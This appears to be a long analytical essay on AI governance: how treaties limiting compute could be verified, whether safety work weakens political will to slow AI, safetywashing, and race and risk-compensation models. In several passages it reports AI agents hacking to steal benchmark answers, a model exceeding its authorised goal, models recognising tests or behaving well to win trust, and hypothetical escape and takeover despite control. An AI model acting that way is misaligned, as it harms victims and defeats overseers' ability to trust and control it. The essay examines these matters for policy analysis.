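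New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and production would stop wherever they could not do this.

They would then have to check what the chips are doing. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running existing models does, so slow cables can make large-scale training impractical while still letting a data centre run those models. Inspectors could also use tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the operator's declared work to see whether the results match. If the checks still left doubt, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed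 off.

The agreement's most contentious part is its limit on research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After four years, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 81 times fewer. The 16 unmonitored chips could then train it in nine days instead of two years, making the threshold nearly useless. So the agreement would also ban research that advances general AI or undermines the checks, but allow narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned work, few enough for governments to watch through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

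The check on research seems by far the weakest, because research doesn't draw measurable power the way a data centre does. A chip registry could slow AI considerably even if research continued, but by this arithmetic it would have to cover smaller and smaller clusters.

### A deal that lets AI advance

The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2040*, relies on similar checks for a different purpose. Its deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 without freezing AI in the meantime.

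Apart from any fear of the technology, China has a reason to sign an agreement because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would improve its position. American officials, alarmed by several advances, learn that they cannot slow down alone without risking a Chinese lead. Once each country can audit the other's data centres, the two set a common limit on how capable AI may be and raise it together. The existing companies still train and sell models, but inside monitored facilities.

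The pace depends partly on how many chips the inspectors miss. They would miss an estimated 1.5% of existing chips, and the planners assume that the other side has put all of them into a secret military project. According to Astral Codex Ten, the planners calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The two governments therefore have to finish the important alignment work within a decade or two. If the inspectors missed 10% of the chips, the safe period would presumably be much shorter. The governments would also be racing against improvements in chips and algorithms, and against the tendency of such agreements to fall apart.

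A reply from the plan's supporters in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* adds that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal, and would struggle to use the legal, expert-level AIs for its research without the monitors noticing. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the search for hidden chips works.

Plan A requires more difficult measurements than the MIRI draft because it allows much more AI. Inspectors can enforce a compute limit by counting, but to enforce a ceiling on capability they have to test models, including models that may recognise the test. Scher and colleagues also point out that checking whether somebody is training a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. In *AI 2040*, data centres in the mid-2030s run millions or billions of AIs as able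 as top human experts, so inspectors would have to do the harder kind of checking constantly.

The plans also differ on research. *AI 2040* requires AI research to be public, so that no company can hide a breakthrough and outsiders can judge whether systems are safe. This makes it harder for the big developers to cheat, but it also gives everyone access to any dangerously efficient algorithm. The draft agreement instead bans the research, which requires monitoring individual scientists.

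In return, Plan A requires a much smaller sacrifice from voters. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a slowdown in which the economy still roughly doubles every year. But only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, which might be hard to defend in an election.

### What inspectors could use now

Some of these tools are ordinary and others hardly exist.

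| Task | Available now | Still needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Satellite images, power use, sales records and inspections, for large sites | Reliable ways to find small, hidden clusters |
| Following new chips | Inspectors at a small number of factories | Exact definitions of which chips and equipment count |
| Checking for banned training | Staff on site, cameras, power and network readings, switching chips off | Controls built into chips that a hostile state cannot defeat |
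| Checking how people use existing models | Company monitoring, of uncertain completeness | Monitoring that stays reliable as models improve |
| Judging a model's danger | Capability tests with safeguards removed | Tests that models don't recognise, and predictions made before training |

Controls built into chips would matter most for a treaty, because governments could monitor the chips remotely without gathering them into inspected buildings. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that controls good enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, while weaker versions might be ready in months. More than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress and saw no reason to shorten it. They are optimistic that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if governments were already tracking those chips.

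Astral Codex Ten's estimate of one or two years for Plan A's monitoring technology looks more optimistic, though it also covers equipment for whole data centres. The blogger had recently recommended grants to organisations developing these tools, so he knows the work better than most commentators and has some stake in its success.

### Whether tools or political will are scarcer

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today, but they write that the political will for it does not exist. If they are right on both points, the main obstacle is political will rather than verification. The two governments could have a workable treaty by using inspectors and cameras and moving many chips, but they don't want one because, by the draft's own account, they are not worried enough about superintelligence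 to stop.

Verification that is "technically sufficient" would still be very intrusive. The draft would gather chips into declared sites, on the grounds that the only other feasible option today is to destroy the existing stock. Foreign officials would inspect American data centres, and operators would have to turn off machines whose use nobody could verify. Secure controls on the chips could remove much of that intrusion. A president who would never accept Chinese inspectors in a data centre might accept a sealed device, so better tools could reduce the political will a treaty needs. This is the argument from cost again, applied to sovereignty and secrets instead of compute bills.

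Checks that are sufficient now may also not stay sufficient, because more efficient algorithms and the spread of chips weaken them each year. Scher and colleagues warn that waiting could undermine the whole scheme. Governments sometimes limit a rule to what they can detect, as they did in 1963 when they left underground explosions out of a nuclear test ban, but that is less attractive if superintelligence gets built through the activity they can't detect.

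Verification tools do not give the US or Chinese government a reason to fear AI, though a frightening test result might. A chip that reports its own activity only helps governments that already want a deal, and no government currently wants one.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes this argument against Plan A, in which an alarmed president quickly compels AI companies, reorganises data centres and commits the country to a decade-long international regime. But private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts decide property claims. Knowing where every chip is would not give a president the power to move it. Scher and colleagues suggest one route in American law, the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation. Owners would surely fight this,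 making it slow and extremely expensive.

Other critics doubt that verification can constrain the conduct of the people in charge, because somebody still has to decide what the evidence means. Unexplained computing time could be a clerical error or a sign of a secret project, and an inspector's superiors may badly want it to be a clerical error. The planners' own account of how the scheme could fail includes regulators who defer too much to the companies, officials who approve systems because they want the work to succeed, and a leader who decides to race ahead and dares the others to stop him. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the AI Futures Project's plan as only half of a deal, with much detail on making computing visible but no actual decision procedures.

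Plan A would put each country's newest computers where the other could reach them, so that a government that broke the agreement would lose the advantage it was after. That might deter a deliberate breach, but it wouldn't help with an official who has convinced himself that there is no breach. The MIRI draft does a little better here because it settles some decisions beforehand. If inspectors can't rule out prohibited use, the chips must be shut off, and either superpower's inspector can withhold approval for a medium-sized training run. Such rules leave less to judgement, though they would also let one side obstruct the other's harmless work out of spite.

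People who build these tools answer both complaints by saying they are preparing for a moment that hasn't come. Scher and colleagues want measures ready for negotiation when world leaders mobilise, and propose starting with confidence-building and transparency, then adding restrictions as political will grows. Astral Codex Ten cites the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens in crises and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. If a frightening incident held politicians' attention for six months, a technology that takes three years to develop would arrive too late unless somebody had already started on it.

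The reply is strong for chip controls, which take a long time to put in place and can't be improvised. It is weaker as a reason to expect a treaty, since governments can leave a finished plan unused indefinitely. It also assumes that the crisis leaves time to act, and that alarmed governments choose the inspection plan instead of racing harder. To use the plan, they would need to have settled mundane details in advance, such as who the inspectors are and which rooms they may enter.

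## The view that safeguards reduce the urgency to slow AI

People who prepare treaties for a future crisis are counting on an incident that frightens politicians into using them. Some supporters of a slowdown worry that safety researchers are making such incidents rarer. They argue that a safeguard could work as intended and still leave the world in more danger, because fixing the visible failures of current systems weakens the case for delaying future ones.

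The worry depends on a theory of politics that Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* illustrates with the September 11 attacks, Covid and the Hugging Face incident. According to the post, people resent even the smallest sacrifices to prepare for a disaster, then accept drastic measures, perhaps too drastic, after the first shock. It concludes that activists should use political capital on preventive action only when waiting for the first shock would be too late. If this is right, preventing early shocks also delays political action.

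### Safety effort as a thermostat

A 2026 version of the argument compares safety effort to a thermostat. Warning signs worry companies, governments and the public, who then put more effort into safety, through regulation and treaties as well as technical work. This makes warning signs rarer, so people relax and the effort slackens until something goes wrong again. Effort therefore hovers around the level that seems adequate given what people have seen. That may be far below what is needed, since a model that behaved well only to win people's trust would give no warning.

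A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI systems would cause 20 alarming incidents a year if nobody worked on safety, and each unit of safety effort prevents one. Companies and governments respond to every incident that still happens with three units of effort. This settles at five incidents a year and 15 units of effort. If a charity then funds four more units, incidents settle at four a year, and companies and governments reduce their effort to 12 units. Total effort is now 16 units, only one more than before the charity's contribution.

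How much of the charity's work gets cancelled depends on how strongly companies and governments react to incidents. If they answered each one with only a quarter of a unit, 3.2 of the charity's four units would be a net gain. So the argument that outside safety work is nearly useless assumes that companies and governments respond vigorously to warning signs. Someone who thinks they mostly ignore warning signs has less reason to worry about losing a few.

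The numbers also don't distinguish between kinds of effort. The three units that companies and governments withdraw might include a delay in training the next model, while the charity's four might go toward improving a chatbot's refusals. Total effort would then be higher, but the world might be less safe.

People who make this argument acknowledge that real adjustments are slow and jerky, and that governments may do too little or too much. The danger also grows as models become more capable, so effort has to keep rising just to hold incidents steady. By their account, OpenAI's effort fell behind, which led to the Hugging Face incident. The models broke in to steal the answers to a benchmark, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called this the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI agent system designing and carrying out such an attack.

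### Work that companies would have paid for

A separate argument would hold even if incidents changed nobody's mind. Companies profit from some safety work because it protects their brands and prevents harm that leads to lawsuits or regulation. In a simple model, a company keeps funding such work until another dollar spent on safety earns no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable. If an outsider does the same work for free, the company saves money and will probably spend most of it on capabilities. If the outsider publishes the work, every company that uses it saves money.

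This changes the conclusion from Shlegeris's model. A company content with the 16% risk it faced under the old techniques could use the better monitor to stay at 16% while giving up about half as much usefulness, so the monitor would make the company faster but no safer.

Until recently, this was a small problem, because companies had little commercial reason to work on the failures that could lead to a catastrophe. They have had more reason since the Hugging Face incident. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also describes safety work as moving from universities to AI companies. A rough test for donors is whether a company could plausibly produce the work within a couple of months. If so, the work is worth much less than it seems.

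Safety jobs inside companies can be useful even if the commercial replacement argument holds. Someone who cares about catastrophe may do the job better than a replacement who chases respectable scores, and might refuse to hide a problem in a way that leaves a model deceptive. Outsiders also sometimes do work that the company would not have done. SecureBio found the weak refusals in a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra after OpenAI's own staff had worked on the model, and a company has an obvious reason to prefer its own tests to an outsider's. The argument seems most convincing for ordinary product reliability and least convincing for work whose value comes from the researcher's independence.

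### Three phases, and what to fund

Warning signs help only if people survive them. The thermostat proposal therefore divides AI development into three phases, according to whether AI systems could take over the world and whether AI control would stop them.

| Phase | What AI systems could do | What this implies for AI control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They could not take over, even without control | Develop the methods but don't install them yet, so that failures stay visible |
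| 2 | They could take over without control, but not with it | Install the methods; companies then catch most failures internally |
| 3 | They could take over despite control | Control no longer suffices, so the systems must have good aims or accept correction |

By the third phase, poor safety would lead to a takeover instead of a warning. People who expect safety to be inadequate by then therefore hope for earlier warning signs large enough to bring about a treaty. They imagine something like the Hugging Face incident, except that the models also copy themselves out of the company and hack more data centres and cryptocurrency holdings before somebody contains them.

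Other kinds of safety work have different effects. Training current models to behave well removes warning signs during the first two phases, and the good behavior may not carry over to the much more capable models of the third. Tests for misalignment have mixed effects in the first phase, because they raise alarm but also let companies fix problems before anything dramatic happens. From the second phase on, they seem mostly beneficial.

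The argument largely does not apply to long-range alignment research, which does little to make today's failures rarer, or to verification research, which does nothing to make them rarer. Companies also have little commercial reason to pay for either, so the argument from commercial incentives favours much the same projects.

Proponents of this view recommend that donors fund verification research and political advocacy about existential risk, including groups such as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AI companies can also offset advocacy by lobbying more, but this at least costs them money, and many people already distrust them. Proponents also want advocates to have plans ready before a crisis. They suspect that countries would be better prepared for pandemics now if lobbying for preparedness had been well funded before Covid.

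They think ordinary safety work does little harm. If researchers withheld it, minor incidents would happen sooner, and companies might respond by doing the same work themselves, which would prevent the larger incidents anyway.

### Postponing the first failure

In 2024 some people went further and argued that AI safety research should stop, or at least be done in private. They said that today's systems fail in obvious and manageable ways, and that researchers who fix these failures help developers economically but leave for later the failures that nobody can understand or anticipate. Without this free help, they argued, development would slow somewhat, and the public would see the harm while people could still manage it.

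Critics pointed out that developers would carry on regardless. More than ten people work on improving AI's capabilities for every one working on safety, so even moving every safety researcher into capabilities work would speed it up by less than 10%. If keeping safety research secret halved its pace, the lost safety progress would far outweigh the benefit of slightly slower capabilities progress. Fixing obvious failures also doesn't create the obscure ones, which may occur anyway. Much of the disagreement was over what "safety" covered, because the proposal made most sense for research that improves current products, and many defenders of safety research had longer-range work in mind.

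The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) put a similar idea into formal terms in *AI Safety*. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not stop her falling. Giving it to her would be wrong, because a fall from higher up would kill her, while a fall now would only break a few bones. Safety measures are like the chalk if a serious AI failure is certain, if more powerful AI does more damage when it fails, and if safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. The philosophers suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They offer the argument as a puzzle whose conclusion most people will find implausible, and ask which premise to give up.

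Someone could deny that safeguards are certain to fail and hope that safety improves faster than danger grows. Those who think failure is certain answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety gets harder to reach while destruction stays easy. This argument is more persuasive against safeguards that must work forever than against those that only need to work until a treaty or a better technique arrives.

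Another reply is that people learn from failures, and learn more from bad ones. If so, safeguards could help politically by preventing the small accidents that people shrug off and leaving a larger one that makes them stop. Cappelen and colleagues call the hope that a single failure would end all climbing "somewhat naive", though they admit they have no knockdown argument against it. The thermostat's proponents have a related worry, that many small early incidents would prompt enough repairs to prevent the large one. Neither argument establishes whether a run of small accidents or one big accident does more to change policy, which matters a great deal here.

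### Looking safe

Safeguards might also reassure people by making companies look responsible, even if the safeguards prevent no accidents. An AI company depends on investors, employees, customers and regulators, any of whom could hold it back if they thought its work too dangerous. So it has an incentive to support research that makes its systems seem safe, whether or not they are. Critics who make this argument compare AI companies with tobacco, drug and oil companies, which hid the harm their products did. Even a team that watches for dangerous capabilities can be good marketing, because it implies that the company's models are about to become extremely powerful.

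Their conclusion that safety researchers at these companies do more harm than good depends on their belief that nobody can make such general systems much safer. Even a small loss of political will makes the world worse if a safeguard achieves nothing, but if the safeguard helps, the loss has to outweigh the benefit to make things worse, as in the arithmetic with *q*. Sceptics add that the conclusion implies companies should spend less on safety, and they would want very solid arguments before accepting that. They doubt that investors or regulators can tell a strong safety team from a weak one, so weakening the team might leave the company looking just as safe. People inside a company who take the danger seriously may also notice troubling results that others would ignore.

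In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked at how a company could pass off ordinary progress as safety progress. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical.

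| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Resistance to deliberately tricky language questions | 81.5% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Tree of Attacks | Resistance to automated attempts to extract harmful answers | −42.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability, so a company could improve its results on them just by training a bigger model. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT correlate at 81.5%. Results on other benchmarks got worse as models became more capable, because the models knew more that would help somebody build a weapon.

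Ren and colleagues wrote that companies often exploit these correlations for public relations, especially under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. Their measurements show that companies could do so, but not how often they do or whether officials believe the resulting claims. A correlated benchmark is not necessarily a bad one, since more capable models may really be more truthful. The complaint is that the company did nothing extra to make them more truthful.

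The models in that study are long obsolete, and a different problem has become more pressing. A capable model may now score well because it recognises the test, as critics suspect of GPT-6 Astra, and a calculation like Ren's cannot distinguish this from a real improvement in behaviour. The word "safetywashing" is still in use, and discussion has moved towards politics. A contributor to *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* favoured agreed red lines and companies' own scaling policies, on which people could cooperate even if they disagree about how close advanced AI is. The contributor also wanted ideas ready for when the next warning signs appear.

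The argument about perceived safety is mostly reasoning from incentives, and the correlation study measured models rather than people's reactions. Experiments could measure how much safety claims calm people, and researchers have run survey experiments on similar effects in other fields.

### Progress as an argument against a pause

In a 2023 debate over whether to pause AI, opponents used optimism about alignment as an argument against a pause. They pointed out that training on people's ratings had turned uncontrollable language models into helpful assistants, and that researchers could inspect and adjust the inside of a model, which they cannot do with a human brain. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they said, alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI to study and had achieved very little. They argued that a pause would bring back that stagnation.

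They also warned that a pause could create an overhang. If chip performance for the same price kept doubling every 2.5 years while training stood still, it would be 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty. When the pause ended, developers could use all of that improvement at once, and AI would advance faster than if nobody had paused.

Supporters of a pause answered that the assistants' good behavior proved little, because training might have taught a model to play a nicer character without changing its aims. They said nobody had ever doubted that a capable AI could work out what people want, and that the failure of earlier research did not show that alignment was easy. Some also objected that they had proposed a temporary measure leading to lasting international rules, while their opponents kept attacking a pause with nothing to follow it.

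In the most explicit version of the case against a pause, the estimated risk of catastrophe from misalignment is 1–2%, while the risk of tyranny is 30–40% if governments manage to enforce a worldwide pause. On those estimates, a pause would add far more risk than it removes. But this conclusion depends less on technical optimism than it seems to. Greenblatt's much higher estimates of takeover risk, about 45% under Plan D and 19% under Plan A, imply that a strong international agreement would reduce the risk by about 26 percentage points, which is still less than 30–40%. Someone who accepted that risk of tyranny, and thought tyranny as bad as an AI takeover, would oppose the pause even on Greenblatt's figures. A way to enforce a treaty with less risk of tyranny would do more to convince this opponent than bad news about alignment.

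Reassurance may also be justified. If researchers have made AI safety an easier problem, people should want a shorter slowdown, and losing support for a longer one does no harm. Safeguards do political damage only when people infer too much from them, for example by taking a well-behaved chatbot as proof that a far more capable system would behave well.

Campaigning to slow AI can also hinder work on safeguards. In *Against doom and pause AI*, segyges argues that if AI is a roughly normal science with substantial risks, campaigning for a moratorium adds noise and makes it harder to win more useful measures, such as interpretability research (the study of what happens inside models), safety evaluations and criteria for releasing models. Someone who shares that premise would want the campaign to stop, much as the campaigners distrust safeguards because they think safeguards weaken support for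 slowing AI.

### The price of a warning

Letting an AI failure happen so that people will notice it means letting someone get hurt, and the victims of a cyberattack or a botched medical decision have not agreed to that. Supporters of the phase model don't propose causing accidents, and they want as many warning signs as possible at the least sacrifice of safety. But a researcher who withholds a working safeguard during the first phase still exposes other people to risk without their consent. If the public found out, the advocates who were supposed to turn the accident into policy could also lose their credibility.

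Alarm may also lead to repairs without a slowdown. After the Hugging Face incident, *Linkpost thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* called for outside auditors to watch companies' internal use of AI, mandatory logs for untested models and reports of serious incidents. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* reports that two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act aimed at models that escape their guardrails. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and expanded its monitoring. The thermostat model predicts that worried companies will respond this way, by adding the control measures that the phase model favors postponing, and that the warning signs will then fade again.

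How officials respond to an incident also depends on which dangers they already understand. If an AI hacks a company, officials who have heard only about hacking will regulate cybersecurity. They will see the hack as a sign of losing control over AI only if someone has already explained that danger to them. This supports the advice to fund advocacy, since accidents alone may not persuade officials.

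The boundary between the phases is even harder to locate. The proponents admit they don't know how long companies need to install control methods or when the second phase begins, though they say it could begin soon. Capability tests might help, but a model that hides an ability would make the first phase seem to last longer than it did. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the research group EleutherAI, tries to model when AI might outrun human oversight. The group presents its model as a proof of concept for part of an early warning system and says it has not built such a system.

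Installing control methods too late would do much more harm than installing them too early. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that there is a 10% chance that the second phase has already begun, and that without control methods the chance of a takeover in that phase is 10% a year. Waiting a year to install them then adds one percentage point of risk. In the earlier example, a slowdown combined with safeguards cut the risk of catastrophe from 19% to 4%. To offset the added risk, waiting would have to make a slowdown about seven percentage points more likely, which is a lot to expect from one more year of visible failures.

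Some safeguards also create warning signs. OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident caught GPT-5.6 Sol going beyond its authorised goal without anyone being hacked. A monitor that blocks an attack leaves a record of the attempt, and if the company has to publish such records, the public learns about the attempt even though it failed. The Hugging Face incident came to light partly because the victim went public, so poor monitoring may mean many failures and few warnings.

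Safeguards therefore conflict most with political will when companies can keep blocked failures secret. If companies had to report them, a safety researcher could install a monitor and the public would still learn about the failures it blocked. These reports would probably cause less alarm, since a failed attack draws less attention than a successful one.

### Safety without a finish line

The phase model assumes a decisive moment, after which AI is either safe or out of control. Critics of the technical approach argued in 2025 that institutions will have to keep working on safety indefinitely. They expect transformative AI to spread, as powerful technologies usually have, and some of the people who get hold of it to be reckless or malicious. Making AI do what its operators want is enough only if those operators are reliably responsible and interactions among many systems cause no harm.

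Nuclear weapons are their main example. Engineers have largely solved the technical problem of making bombs that go off when their owners want them to and not otherwise, but the danger of nuclear war remains because of the institutions that own the weapons. The critics think a future AI disaster is unlikely to come from people who followed the best safety practices of the day. They would put more effort into building expertise in government, making companies open and accountable, and preparing for disasters. They also observe that defining the problem as purely technical suits AI companies, because the proposed solution is for those companies to build and align superintelligence, which would make them enormously rich and powerful.

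Technical researchers replied that they already talk about governance constantly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had left technical alignment for policy work, and large funders and career advisers were also supporting governance. The critics answered that they were objecting to what people do, and that much of the field, especially at the leading companies, still acts as though a technical solution would be enough.

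The researchers' better reply was an analogy with laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. Some still take inadequate precautions, but inventing safer laboratories is worthwhile anyway. The world needs people who make safe equipment cheap and easy to use, others who press laboratories to use it, and others who argue that some experiments shouldn't happen at all. Slowing AI wouldn't remove the need for technical safety work. A commenter on *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* noted that even people who think no current research is promising, and want a little time only to win much more, ultimately rely on technical progress.

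Another objection is that powerful AI would transform the institutions themselves. If people can keep such systems under control for a few decades, the systems might help them solve coordination problems that now look permanent, and the task of control would eventually end. The critics think this is too close to believing in a saviour. The disagreement affects how valuable a warning is. A dramatic incident that delays AI may be valuable to someone who expects a single dangerous transition in the next few years, whereas someone who expects decades of incidents has less use for any one of them and more for officials who will keep reading the reports after press coverage stops.

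## The view that safeguards do little, or do harm, without rules

If no law requires a new safeguard, careful developers will use it and careless ones may not. If the safeguard also slows down the developers who use it, it helps the careless ones outcompete them. This is a reason to doubt that safety research helps, regardless of how voters or officials react to it.

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, makes this argument from four premises. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.) First, companies with more capable AI improve it faster. Second, cautious companies, which hold themselves to higher safety standards, progress more slowly than reckless ones. Third, reckless companies are more likely to kill everyone. Fourth, unless the AI safety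 movement has a strong policy arm, cautious companies will adopt more of the new safeguards than reckless ones.

The post's author then imagines three futures. In the first, which the author thinks describes the present, safety research is strong and policy is weak. Researchers keep showing that more safeguards are necessary, but only the cautious companies install them. Investors move to the faster companies, whose AI also helps to build its successors, until the cautious companies hardly matter. If research and policy are both weak, cautious companies still do some extra checking, but this slows them so little that luck or a breakthrough could put one of them in front. If both are strong, every company has to pass the same checks, and those that evade them pay fines and lose customers. The author wants much more money for lobbying and advocacy, taken from research budgets only if necessary.

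Whether safeguards do harm in this story depends on how much they reduce the cautious companies' chance of leading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 40% if a reckless company leads and 20% if a cautious one does, and that each is equally likely to lead, so the overall risk is 30%. Now suppose only the cautious company adopts safeguards, which halve its risk to 10%. If they reduce its chance of leading from 50% to 40%, the overall risk falls to 28%, but if they reduce it to 30%, the overall risk rises to 31%. The safeguards increase the overall risk if the cautious company's chance of leading falls below one in three. If the reckless company also adopts a few safeguards and its risk falls to 35%, that threshold drops to one in five.

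The author calls the premise that caution slows a company down "perhaps the weakest", but defends it. Safety checks use computing power, and a failed check means tracing the fault and retraining the model. Cautious companies may also refuse profitable contracts, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the US Department of Defense. The author acknowledges that the leading companies have similar capabilities although they differ on safety. This is evidence that caution has not slowed companies much so far, but the argument is mainly about a future in which small leads grow quickly.

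There is better evidence that companies adopt safeguards unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says companies' safety frameworks vary substantially in scope, thresholds and enforceability, and cites a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of what experts agree on, adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. But uneven adoption doesn't show that the companies that adopt safeguards fall behind.

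### Spending safety on speed

Even a company that installs a safeguard may lose much of the safeguard's benefit by going faster. Economists call this risk compensation, and the usual examples are drivers with seatbelts and cyclists with helmets. It can happen in Redwood Research's safety-usefulness model, where a reasonable developer weighs safety against usefulness.

The model is only an illustration. A developer picks a speed *s* between 0 and 1, and the risk of a disaster is *a* × *s*, where *a* is the risk at full speed. The developer's reward is proportional to its speed, but it gets nothing if there is a disaster, so it expects to earn *s*(1 − *as*). This is largest at *s* = 1/(2*a*), provided that this speed is at most 1. The risk at that speed is *a* × 1/(2*a*), which is one half whatever the value of *a*.

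| Risk at full speed (*a*) | Speed the developer picks | Risk of disaster | Risk with a legal speed limit of 0.5 | Risk if the developer also loses 0.5 in a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 25% |

A safeguard that halves *a* from 1 to 0.5 lets the developer double its speed, and the risk stays at 50%. Its expected reward doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, so the developer gets the entire benefit of the safeguard. With a legal speed limit of 0.5, the same safeguard cuts the risk to 25%. A safeguard that lowers *a* to 0.25 also cuts the risk to 25%, even without a speed limit, because the developer is already at its maximum speed.

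The last column shows a developer that could lose more than its reward, perhaps its existing business. It starts more cautiously, at a speed of 0.25. Halving *a* removes part of its reason for caution, so it triples its speed, and the risk rises from 25% to 37.5%. Further reductions in *a* raise the risk to a peak of 40%, and it returns to 25% only when *a* has fallen to a quarter of its original value. The legal limit of 0.5 would help less here because this developer started well below it. After the first halving, the limit would keep the risk at 25%, the same as before the safeguard.

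These results depend on some strong assumptions. Speed costs nothing, so only danger holds the developer back. If going faster also costs money (0.5*s², say), halving *a* lowers the risk from 33% to 25%. The risk would have fallen to 17% at an unchanged speed, so the developer's extra speed cancels half of the reduction. The results also assume that the developer knows how dangerous its system is and how much the safeguard helps, and that it ignores the harm a disaster does to others. A company that installed a monitor without changing its plans would keep the full benefit.

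The developer in this model would speed up even though it has no rivals. The closest published model adds competition. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces an interactive version of that model, developed in 2022 by Robert Trager and four co-authors. They imagine a breakthrough that makes many AI systems safer at little cost and that every company knows about. Companies can use it to build riskier and more capable systems, and competition can erase the entire safety benefit. The exception is a company already at a "performance boundary", beyond which more capability is prohibitively expensive. Like the developer at the speed ceiling, it can use the breakthrough only to become safer.

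Reckless companies are the most likely to be at that boundary, so Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies don't care much about safety. Companies that are already somewhat careful have room to speed up, and for them only the largest improvements are sure to help. According to the forum post, reckless companies won't install safeguards at all. Both could be right, in which case the companies that would benefit most from a safeguard are the least likely to use it.

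A safeguard can also make things worse overall in Trager's model, as in the middle row of the last column, but only if the safeguard works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation thinks this combination is highly unlikely in practice. A partial loss of the benefit is much more plausible than a net increase in risk.

### Several companies in a race

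Competition gives companies more reason to hurry. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. As more companies enter the market, each devotes a larger share to speed. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

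*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the harm from competition. It models a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical companies each use 5% of their computing power for safety research and choose how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that protects later models, so a slower company is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any company wipes out the stakes of all three, but a company that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

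Gan calculates how much danger a month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, a running total that reaches 1.39 when the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If the companies decided together, they would accept any month of delay that removed at least 0.0025, enough to offset the loss from getting their money later. A company deciding alone counts only its own third of the hazard, so its minimum triples to 0.0075. Its fear of losing the prize adds another 0.075. A racing company therefore refuses a month of delay unless the delay removes about 0.083, 33 times what the companies would require together.

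| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, and safety research is 25% more productive | 61% | Shorter | 66% |
| They race, and safety research is twice as productive | 95% | Shorter still | 44% |
| One company nearly stops, and its two rivals respond | 35% at the rivals | Longer for all three | 57% |
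| A common rule delays everyone by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule has no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In this model, companies respond to every safety gain by moving faster, which cancels part of the gain. When safety research is 25% more productive, the risk falls to 66%, but it would fall to 63% if companies kept to their old pace. Across the improvements Gan tested, racing cancels 26–34% of the benefit. Without any rule, doubling the productivity of safety research lowers the risk to 44%, slightly lower than under a binding rule that allows a year of delay. Technical work therefore reduces risk substantially in this model. Only the rule with no time limit results in a much lower risk, and it would reduce capability research to almost nothing for nearly six years.

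A single company that restrains itself achieves 27% of what the same restraint would achieve as a common rule. Gan argues that voluntary safety audits, like those in the White House's September accord, would not slow the race because they leave each company with as much reason to hurry as before. Publishing every capability finding immediately would slow the race as much as a common rule would, since nobody could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

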